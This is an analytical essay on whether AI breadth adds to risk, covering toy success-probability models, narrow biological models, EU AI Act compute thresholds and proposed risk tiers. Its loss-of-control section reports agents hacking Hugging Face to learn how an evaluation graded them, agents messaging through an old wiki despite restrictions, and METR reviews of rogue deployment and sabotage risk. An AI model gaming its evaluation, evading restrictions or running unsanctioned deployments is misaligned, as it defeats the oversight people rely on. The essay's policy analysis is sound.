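No published data yet show whether broader AI systems cause more harm, so the case for counting breadth rests on arguments about how it might. A fair comparison holds peak capability fixed. If two systems are equally good in their strongest domain and differ only in that one is also competent in many others, any difference in risk must come from that added competence.

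### A plan with five steps

Many harmful plans need several skills, and a plan can fail at its weakest step. Suppose a plan has five steps, each needing a different skill, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. A generalist system has a 0.7 chance at every step. A specialist has a 0.99 chance at one step and 0.1 at the other four. Working alone, their chances of finishing are

Generalist: 0.7⁵ = 0.17, or 17%

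Specialist: 0.99 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now suppose a skilled person, with a 0.9 chance at any step, takes over wherever the system is weaker:

Generalist and person: 0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59%

Specialist and person: 0.99 × 0.9⁴ = 0.65, or 65%

The specialist now helps more than the generalist. The generalist is worse than the person at every step, so the person does all the work and has a 59% chance, the same as without any AI. The specialist raises that chance by six percentage points.

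These two systems have different peaks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. The last column of the table adds a broad system with the same peak as the specialist, with 0.99 at one step and 0.7 at the other four.

| Who fills the gaps | No AI | Generalist | Specialist | Broad system with the same peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 17% | 0.01% | 24% |
| A person with 0.5 per step | 3% | 17% | 6% | 24% |
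| A person with 0.7 per step | 17% | 17% | 24% | 24% |
| A person with 0.9 per step | 59% | 59% | 65% | 65% |

With the peak fixed at 0.99, greater breadth raises the chance of success from 0.01% to 24% if nobody else can do the missing steps, but adds nothing if the person is at least as good as the system at those steps. So a novice gains most from a system with no serious weakness, while an expert group gains most from one that is better than the group at something. The total effect on risk depends on how many novices and expert groups would try, which nobody knows.

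These figures also depend on the assumption that the steps are independent. If the generalist tends to succeed or fail at all five steps together, its chance of success could be as high as 70%. With up to three tries per step, the generalist working alone has an 87% chance and the specialist only 0.5%, but with 20 tries the specialist's chance rises to 60%. Retries don't help when nobody can tell whether a step worked, or when a failed step reveals the plan.

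### Narrow models in biology

Specialised biological models are the best evidence that a system can be hazardous without being broad. Evo 1 and Evo 2 learned from DNA sequences instead of human language. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King, Driscoll and colleagues used them to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The experiment shows that a narrow model can write a working genome, although bacteriophages don't infect people and Evo's developers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

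Protein-design software raises a similar concern. Companies that make DNA to order use screening programs to check orders for sequences from known threats. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used publicly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 hazardous proteins, and the screening programs missed many of them. After updates, the programs still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the variants would have been harmful.

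None of these tools can plan a project or answer a question in English. A rule based on breadth alone would put them in the lowest tier, and the EU study's procedure would exclude them before testing because they can't take instructions for varied tasks. For harms like these, a regulator needs to test the dangerous skill directly.

But King's team did the rest of the work, adapting the models, filtering their designs and carrying out the laboratory experiments, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. The biological models are therefore strong evidence that breadth isn't *necessary* for danger, but they don't rule out that breadth adds to it. A novice might not be able to install a genome model, let alone judge its output.

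A general model could help with that. If a generalist with a 0.7 chance at each step can operate the specialist, the pair has a 24% chance of completing the five-step plan without a skilled person, the same as the broad system with the specialist's peak. General models also raise concerns in biology on their own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. He doesn't say how much of the danger comes from the models' knowledge of biology and how much from their ability to help with the rest of the work.

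### General capability from narrow services

If a generalist can operate a specialist, a larger group of narrow systems might together cover almost every task. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could become general this way, without any single system resembling a general mind.

Drexler argues that most AI systems provide a service, such as translation or speech recognition, and that developers can build complex services by combining narrower ones, including some that coordinate the others. AI can also increasingly automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as suggesting and testing designs. Once AI services can develop new services, the collection can expand to cover whatever task someone needs. He calls the result "comprehensive AI services".

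Drexler uses translation to show that a narrow service can draw on broad knowledge. An excellent translation system might need knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its only task is to turn one text into another. A tester would call it general based on its knowledge but narrow based on its functions.

He expects this arrangement to be safer than a single self-modifying agent, partly because developers can extensively test stable products with specific purposes before release. But he warns that AI services still bring "ample risks", such as empowering bad actors and making it easier to build dangerous agents.

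In the five-step plan, five specialists, each with a 99% chance of completing a different step, would finish 95% of the time if they coordinated perfectly. If each of the four handovers between them had a 90% chance of working, they would finish 62% of the time. They would still finish the plan more often than the generalist with a 70% chance at each step, as long as each handover had at least a 65% chance of working.

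Coordination may be harder than that. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models coordination as a separate skill and shows that a team of specialists can have a mix of abilities that none of its members has. But it also reports that OpenAI researchers who have run thousands of agents on open mathematical problems warn that agents trained together easily end up working independently instead of dividing the labour. In the paper's model, even an early general AI that matches the average person at both tasks and coordination doesn't coordinate well enough to get increasing returns from teamwork.

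*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) predicts that such networks will stay sparse while agents are expensive to deploy, and will become denser as agents adopt common communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol. These standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents' own skills.

*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) argues that an operator could make a group of agents much more capable just by improving how messages pass between them. The agents themselves would not change, so a regulator who tests them one at a time would miss the difference. The paper predicts that crude agents would sustain only a few roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, rather than a whole organisation. It also predicts that coordination can appear suddenly, though this theoretical result needs confirmation in real systems. Testing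 agents individually would miss even a gradual improvement in coordination.

Drexler's argument leaves open that breadth affects risk, but it shows that a rule can measure breadth in the wrong place. If an operator connects fifty narrow services, a harmful plan can draw on all of them, so the breadth that matters is that of the whole collection.

### Loss of control

When someone misuses an AI system, that person can help carry out the plan. A system that has escaped human control may have no one knowingly helping it, so the top row of the table is more relevant. It might have to break into computers, obtain money or computing power, hide from investigators and survive attempts to shut it down. A system that was superb at hacking but had none of the other skills would probably fail. Some proposals for risk tiers therefore place the greatest danger where autonomy, generality and intelligence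 are all high.

A system could still get around its weaknesses by deceiving people or using other AI systems. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes this case and others, including one in which agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. The agents needed skill with software and networks, but not competence across most fields of human work.

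A serious objection to the argument from breadth is that a system may need only a few specific abilities to escape control. If so, adding poetry, tax law and cookery to the abilities of a system that is already good at hacking would hardly change the risk, but each addition would raise a generality score that counts all kinds of task equally.

Evidence on current systems also concerns specific abilities. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examines "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without the company's permission. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, the agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments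 to become substantially more plausible within months.

In October 2026, METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

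Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, but other METR reviews are consistent with it. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also cited limited capabilities as a reason that Claude Opus 4 posed low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

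"Limited capabilities" could mean too little breadth or too little skill in a few critical areas. Anthropic's argument focuses on the second. In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities. It says this claim might not hold if the models are better at covert action than it believes, or if their capabilities change suddenly with scale.

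The five-step plan shows why one missing ability can matter. A system with a 0.9 chance of success at four steps and 0.01 at the fifth finishes 0.7% of the time. Raising its weakest skill to 0.9 increases that to 59%, but perfecting one of the other four has almost no effect. A simple count of the system's skills rises only 25%, from four to five, while its chance of finishing rises ninetyfold. For loss of control, it is therefore better to measure the weakest *necessary* skill than to count everything a system can do.

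People's ability to stay in control of an AI system depends on more than how capable the system is. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, lists other properties that matter, including whether a system runs for long periods without a reset, whether it can model and modify itself, and whether an operator can interrupt or correct it. A narrow trading program that runs for years and can rewrite its own code might be harder to control than a broad chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations.

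The risk from a general system also depends on its reliability. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents can do far more tasks than they can do reliably, and that this gap protects against a takeover for now. A plan with 100 independent steps has a 37% chance of success if each step has a 99% chance, but only a 0.6% chance if each step has a 95% chance. Success on a wide range of short tests is therefore weak evidence that a system could carry out a long plan. Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to last, and it protects less if a system can notice its mistakes and try again.

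### More uses than anyone can test

Breadth also makes dangerous behaviour harder to find before release, partly because the number of task combinations grows much faster than the number of tasks. Ten kinds of task form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

To be 95% confident that a system fails dangerously less than once in every 1,000 times it is put to one use, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without such a failure. Doing this for all 4,950 pairs would take about 15 million trials and would still miss uses that nobody had thought of. *The perilous state of frontier AI* similarly argues that tests run in predefined environments, while real use exposes a model to an unbounded set of situations, including deliberate attacks.

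Developers can introduce a narrow system more gradually. Skorburg describes how Waymo first deployed its cars with safety drivers in a marked-off part of suburban Phoenix that had new roads and sunny weather. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Language-model agents reached the public without a comparable restriction. That difference comes partly from the companies' decisions, because a developer could also release a general model for a few uses at first and add more later.

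Breadth may also shift testing from many systems to one more than it increases the total amount of testing. A hundred narrow systems need a hundred sets of tests, although a regulator who worries only about catastrophes can skip most of them. If one general factor explains most of the differences between language models, results in a few fields also help predict ability in the rest.

This reply works better for ability than for behaviour. Resistance to jailbreaks, for instance, is only weakly related to general capability, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not in another. Someone also has to connect separate narrow systems before they can act together, which gives operators and regulators a chance to examine the combination. With a general model, a user can combine skills in a single prompt.

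### Generality and predictability

Burden and Hernández-Orallo accept that breadth makes safety guarantees slower to build, but they also argue that generality can make a system more predictable. In this argument, a system is more general if the curve of its success rate against task difficulty falls more steeply. For example, a system that always succeeds up to difficulty 5 and never beyond it has the same capability (area under the curve) as one that succeeds half the time at every difficulty from 0 to 10, but it is more general.

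At equal capability, the more general system does worse on the hardest tasks. Burden and Hernández-Orallo think this could be dangerous, because hard tasks may have worse consequences and people may understand them less well. But the more general system's failures are easier to anticipate. Its users can trust it with all the easy tasks and withhold the hard ones, whereas users of the less general system can't tell in advance which half of the easy tasks it will fail.

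Whether the general system is safer depends on where harm comes from. If an assistant causes harm by failing at easy tasks, such as reminding a patient to take a medicine, the general system is safer. If harm comes from failing at unavoidable hard tasks, such as controlling a reactor in an unusual emergency, the less general system is safer. For misuse, the general system is again safer, because the hardest harmful tasks are the ones society most wants the system to fail at.

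This comparison holds the area under the curve fixed, not the peak. If one system succeeds up to difficulty 5 in half of all domains and another does so in every domain, they have the same peak, but the second has twice the area. The second system is at least as good as the first in every domain, so the result about the hardest tasks doesn't apply. The trade-off arises only when a system gains breadth by giving up peak performance, as might happen with a fixed amount of computation.

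Burden and Hernández-Orallo consider both low and high capability dangerous. An incompetent system can hurt people by failing at its job, although its operators can usually foresee this. A very capable system can reach its goal in ways nobody expected. Once it is more capable than its assessors, they can't fully predict its choices, because doing so would require the same ability. Generality increases the number of domains where this could happen. Burden and Hernández-Orallo also suggest that a system that is both very capable and general could find weaknesses in its surroundings and use them to escape its restrictions.

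They define their third property, control, in a simple grid world, where an agent has a fixed number of moves to reach a goal and may fall into a pit, which traps it until the episode ends. An environment's difficulty is 1 minus the chance that an agent moving at random would reach the goal. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. One that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is a specialist. For agent π in environment μ,

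control = H_max − H(μ, π)

where H is the entropy of the squares the agent is likely to visit, a measure of how unpredictable its route is, and H_max is the largest possible entropy. The overall control score averages this over the environments where the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Risk is the probability of falling into a pit, averaged over *all* environments.

They claim that greater control reduces risk, since an agent with a more predictable route is less likely to stray from a successful path into a pit. But control could improve a great deal without reducing most of the risk. A trapped agent can't reach the goal, so in the environments that count towards control, the chance of falling into a pit is already at most δ. If δ is 0.05 and those environments make up 60% of the total, they can contribute at most 3 percentage points to the overall risk, while the other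 40% of environments can contribute up to 40.

The difficulty scale is also flawed. Difficulty h is defined so that an agent moving at random succeeds with probability 1 − h. The area under that agent's curve is therefore half the maximum, yet Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe the agent's capability as low. They present the grid as an illustration and report no experiments with it, but they note that capable and general agents in this world may still carry a high risk.

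### One flaw in many sectors

If hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the same general model, one flaw can affect all of them at once. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare this to the 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud email service, in which attackers compromised US institutions and may have endangered all of Microsoft's customers. Because Microsoft's cloud services are closely connected, even customers who use only some of them can be exposed.

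Sharing a model doesn't necessarily increase the *average* harm. In a hypothetical example, ten sectors each use a model with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year.

| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of sectors affected | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one sector fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | Almost zero | 1% |

The shared model fails less often, but each failure affects every sector. If total harm is the sum of the harm in each sector, the two arrangements have the same expected harm. But sectors often depend on one another in an emergency, so harm may grow faster than the number of sectors affected. If it grows with the square of that number, the expected harm is about nine times as high with the shared model.

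A general model could also have fewer flaws than ten specialised ones. One well-funded team may find problems that ten small teams would miss, and a single repair then reaches every sector. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss a statistical version of this argument, Stein's paradox. Pooling the data on three or more quantities can give a lower total error than estimating each one separately, even if the quantities are unrelated. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for one sector may get worse. Pooling also gives attackers more opportunities, because malicious data from one source can affect results for everyone.

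This argument is weak as a case for measuring generality because whether a flaw is shared depends on how many organisations use a system, not on how many tasks it can do. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which was narrow but very widely used, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. A general model that only one laboratory uses can't cause such a failure.

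Breadth makes wide use more likely, since a model that can draft contracts, write software and answer patients' questions can be sold in all three markets. But the products built on it may each be narrow. A regulator who measured each product's breadth would see a contract tool, a coding tool and a medical tool, and could miss that all three would fail together if the shared model failed.

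## Generality in laws and proposed tiers

The EU AI Act places duties on the developer of a shared model and on the firms that sell products built on it. It sorts products mainly by their use, so a tool for screening job applicants will face strict rules from December 2027 however narrow it is. It sorts models first by whether they are general enough to count as "general-purpose AI models", and then sorts those by whether they carry systemic risk, which depends mainly on their capability, training compute or impact.

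The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide to the law, describes the law as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. That description fits the second step but leaves out the first, where generality determines which models the rules cover.

According to the European Commission, the developer of any general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also test for and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the general duties but must meet all the systemic-risk duties.

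### From generality to compute

The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but gives no test for either. The European Commission concluded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it couldn't write a precise list of the tasks a model must perform, and it wanted a rule that small companies could check easily. Under its criterion, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (FLOP) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

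Training compute combines a model's size with the amount of data it learned from. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters after about 170 billion. The Commission started from a billion parameters because that figure appears in a recital of the Act.

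The restriction on outputs selects more strongly for breadth. The Commission argues that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. It considers image and video generators narrower, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of images or videos.

A model that meets the criterion isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it can still qualify if it is broad and competent. The table shows how the Commission applies these exceptions to some hypothetical models.

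| Model | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on varied text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Language model with few abilities | 10²² | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10²⁴ | Yes | Not if this is all it can do |
| Music with lyrics, from text prompts | 10²⁴ | Yes | Not if this is all it can do |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10²⁴ | Yes, according to the Commission | Not if this is all it can do |
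| Chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Weather modelling | 10²⁴ | No | No |

(The entry for image resolution doesn't fit the wording of the criterion. The Commission's reason is that the model can generate images, but the criterion mentions only generating them from text, and an image enhancer starts from another image.)

The examples of narrow models are all easy to classify. A model trained only to write software would be harder, because the Commission counts code as text and someone could describe programming as one task or as hundreds. Music raises the same problem, because the Commission treats generating any song as a narrow set of tasks but generating any picture as a potentially wide one, without explaining the difference. Applying the exceptions therefore requires the judgement about breadth that the compute threshold was meant to avoid.

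### What compute shows about breadth

For language models trained on varied text, compute is a reasonable guide to breadth, because a model trained with too little compute is unlikely to be competent at many tasks. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which meets the criterion, and its smaller versions scored near chance on the 57-subject test.

But compute measures how much training a model had, not how varied it was. The chess model in the table uses ten times the threshold but only plays chess. Compute is also a weak measure of competence, because better data or methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and may later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

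Changes made after the original training can also use little compute relative to their effect. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could fine-tune a model on virology with 1% of that compute and stay far below the limit, even if the model became much better at virology.

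### The systemic-risk step

A general-purpose model carries systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. This is a hundred times the threshold for the first step.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption, because it considers them a way to manage the risk rather than proof that there was none.

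The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including how many tasks the model can do without further training and how well it adapts to new ones. Task diversity and transfer breadth can therefore count in the second step too, although the annex sets no minimum for either.

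The two steps leave out dangerous specialized models. The Act's systemic-risk tier includes only general-purpose models, so its duties don't apply to a model that only designs viral genomes, whatever its compute or capability. Other laws may cover such a model.

The definition also creates a difficulty for general models because "most advanced" is relative, so a model can stop qualifying when better ones are released. That makes sense if systemic risk comes mainly from new and poorly understood abilities, but less so if the harm has a fixed difficulty. For example, if a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, releasing a better model doesn't make the first one safer.

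### The EU threshold in late 2026

The 10²⁵ compute threshold dates from 2023. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed reviewing the threshold as a priority for the year, but that the Commission gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

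The EU then amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the tests for systemic risk. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still sets the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines, a change covered in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

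The Commission can change the number without another law. Article 51 requires it to adjust the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the 2026 regulation preserves that power. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states have three months to object to a change, and can extend that by another three. A change the Commission sends them in December 2026 can't take effect before March 2027 unless both agree to it early.

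Raising the threshold would bring the tier closer to the legal definition, since many models above 10²⁵ FLOP are no longer among the most advanced. It would also remove some models from the tier that are no less capable than before. The Commission could still designate any of them individually, but it would have to justify each designation, whereas the presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer.

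California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, has a similar structure to the EU law but a higher compute threshold. It covers models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Its description of generality is based partly on what the developer designed, whereas the EU definition is based on what the model displays, and neither law includes a way to measure generality.

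### A capability score in place of compute

Benchmarks could identify the most advanced models more directly. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest using the first principal component of a set of benchmark scores. Like the procedure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, their study was written for the Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

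They illustrate the method with 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the 57-subject test), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). With each result on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula is

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A regulator chooses a reference model, and every model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an example. Nine of the 33 models reach that level, including GPT-4o. They note that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025.

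This method can rate a model higher or lower than compute would. The table estimates compute using a rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token. For DeepSeek-V3, it counts only the 37 billion parameters that the model uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters × tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10²⁵? | Score | Above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 0.52 | No |
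| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | 1.83 | Yes |

The compute rule puts Llama in the stricter tier and leaves out the model that did better on all four benchmarks. In the other Joint Research Centre study, Llama also scored below 4.0, the suggested threshold for being general-purpose at all. A regulator could therefore place the same model in any of three categories, depending on the method.

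The score measures capability rather than breadth, because a high result on one benchmark makes up for a low one on another. A hypothetical model with 95% on MATH, 97% on HumanEval, 60% on MMLU-Pro and 35% on GPQA-diamond would score 1.56, well above GPT-4o, although GPT-4o does better on the two knowledge tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond.

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues added a step that would change that result. Instead of running every test on every model, they would first exclude models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro, and then those below 40% on GPQA-diamond or 45% on MATH. The lopsided model would fail the first test. These minimums in effect require breadth, but they also let developers easily avoid the label by having a model deliberately do badly on one test. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, and they would ban training on the test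 questions to lower a score.

The ranking is fairly stable. Removing any one benchmark leaves about 96% of model pairs in the same order, partly because the four benchmarks have nearly equal weight, which makes the score close to a simple average. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simple average as an alternative that more people would understand, and it seems the better choice for a law.

Even when the ranking is stable, some models can fall close to the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and four more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond would have taken it past GPT-4o. Some of the data are also plainly wrong. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, has 73.3% on the hardest MATH problems, slightly above o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 ranks near the bottom because it kept running out of space before it answered. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge many known failures and present the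 exercise as a proof of concept. The first component's 69% share of the variation is therefore not a reliable estimate, and the weights are unsuitable for a real rule.

They recommend revising the benchmarks, reference model and threshold every six months. The compute threshold has stayed the same since 2023, so a legislature that wanted to use this method would have to give the regulator a much faster way to make these updates.

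### Counting users

The Act also allows impact to count, and impact depends partly on how many people use a model. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one political view may have little effect on each user but a large effect on a society where millions use it.

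Such a model doesn't have to be at the frontier. Röttger and colleagues consider risks from reach less severe than those from frontier capabilities, and don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think the risks from reach are almost certainly materialising already, through ordinary use.

They propose that companies offering access to a model report each month how many people sent it more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up the reports for each model, because many companies may host the same open-source model. Only companies with thousands of users would have to report, and reach would start to affect a model's classification at perhaps millions of users. Annex XIII sets a much lower figure for businesses. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users.

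The Act doesn't make clear whether reach alone can put a model in the systemic-risk tier. One recital treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 lets the Commission act on equivalent "capabilities or an impact". But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues consider a reach criterion legally feasible, but they don't settle whether the Act allows the Commission to demand the monthly reports.

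Reach is a more direct measure than generality of the danger that one flaw will affect many sectors, but this version of reach would miss some of the most serious cases. If a hospital group uses one account to sort two million patients' referral letters, the patients don't count, because they never interact with the model. Röttger and colleagues exclude such indirect exposure because otherwise almost every internet user would count, and they leave use in critical services outside their study. A regulator worried about shared failures would need to know which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on a model, as well as how many people interact with it.

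### Counting strong properties

The Future of Life Institute gives generality a larger role. Its 2025 proposal counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A cap on computation takes precedence over this count.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
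| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approval of an assessment that limits the risk of major harm to an authorised level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal verification that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

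Strong autonomy means carrying out long tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight, as a self-driving car or a trading bot does. Strong generality means having a wide range of uses, doing tasks that developers didn't specifically train the system for, and learning new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best.

These descriptions have no test or score behind them and can conflict with other people's judgements. The institute lists image generators as lacking strong generality, but the Commission's criterion includes them. The institute also lists MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, as strongly general, while the Commission's examples exclude models that only play games. MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari games without being given the rules, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The learning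 method is general and each trained network is narrow, so MuZero's classification depends on which of them a regulator assesses.

The next table applies the scheme to several systems. The institute itself assigns tiers to AlphaFold, GPT-3 and o3, and the other systems' tiers follow from its definitions.

| System | Strong properties | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Intelligence | 1 |
| GPT-3 | Generality | 1 |
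| Program that only designs pathogens, at expert level | Intelligence | 1 |
| Self-driving car that matches expert drivers | Autonomy, intelligence | 2 |
| MuZero | Generality, intelligence | At least 2 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Generality, intelligence | 2 |

The pathogen program gets the same tier as AlphaFold and a lower one than a system that plays board games, because the count gives each property equal weight and doesn't account for what the system is good at. A regulator could fix the pathogen case by adding a separate rule for dangerous domains, but that rule would then be sorting systems by risk, which is the purpose of the tiers.

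The definition of intelligence creates another problem. To be rated strong in intelligence, a narrow system needs expert skill only at its best tasks, but a general system needs it across a broad range. Suppose developers add mediocre ability in law, coding and a hundred other fields to an expert chemistry program. The program gains generality but loses its strong intelligence rating, so it stays in Tier 1, even though its peak capability hasn't changed and the scheme is supposed to count breadth.

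The top of the scale is also open to dispute. AI agents now work on long tasks across many fields, which suggests they belong in Tier 3. But Epoch AI's finding that no leading model met its standards for employees could support the view that they still lack expert skill across a broad range. Under this scheme, a developer would need either an approved risk assessment or a formal proof, depending on how that disagreement is resolved.

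### The argument for combining the properties

Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, gives a fuller case for the scheme in *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that people are so effective because they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that no software has yet had all three at the level of top human experts. A system that did could replace people outright, and would be very hard to control because its makers could not fully understand or predict it. Systems that lack at least one of the properties can remain tools, with risks that governments already know how to manage.

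Aguirre would therefore put hard limits on computation and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so they would have to pay even if they weren't negligent. Developers of more limited systems could get protection from this liability, which would give companies a reason to build those systems instead.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for loss of control but weaker for misuse, because a skilled team can supply the autonomy and breadth that a specialised tool lacks. King's team did this with genome models.

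Even for loss of control, the argument better supports a special rule for systems with all three properties than tiers based on the number of properties. If the danger appears only when a system has all three, moving from one to two should matter much less than moving from two to three. The institute's requirements do rise steeply at Tier 3, but its scheme treats every pair of properties as equally risky.

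The properties also differ in how easily someone can add them after release. A user can often make a chatbot more autonomous by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop, but can't easily make a protein predictor do legal work. A developer who gained protection from liability by removing autonomy might therefore leave most of the danger in place. Removing generality would be a more stable basis for that protection, although someone could still restore generality by connecting many narrow services.

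### Thresholds by domain of harm

The largest AI companies' own safety frameworks instead set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a "high" and a "critical" level for each. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, covers similar areas and adds harmful manipulation.

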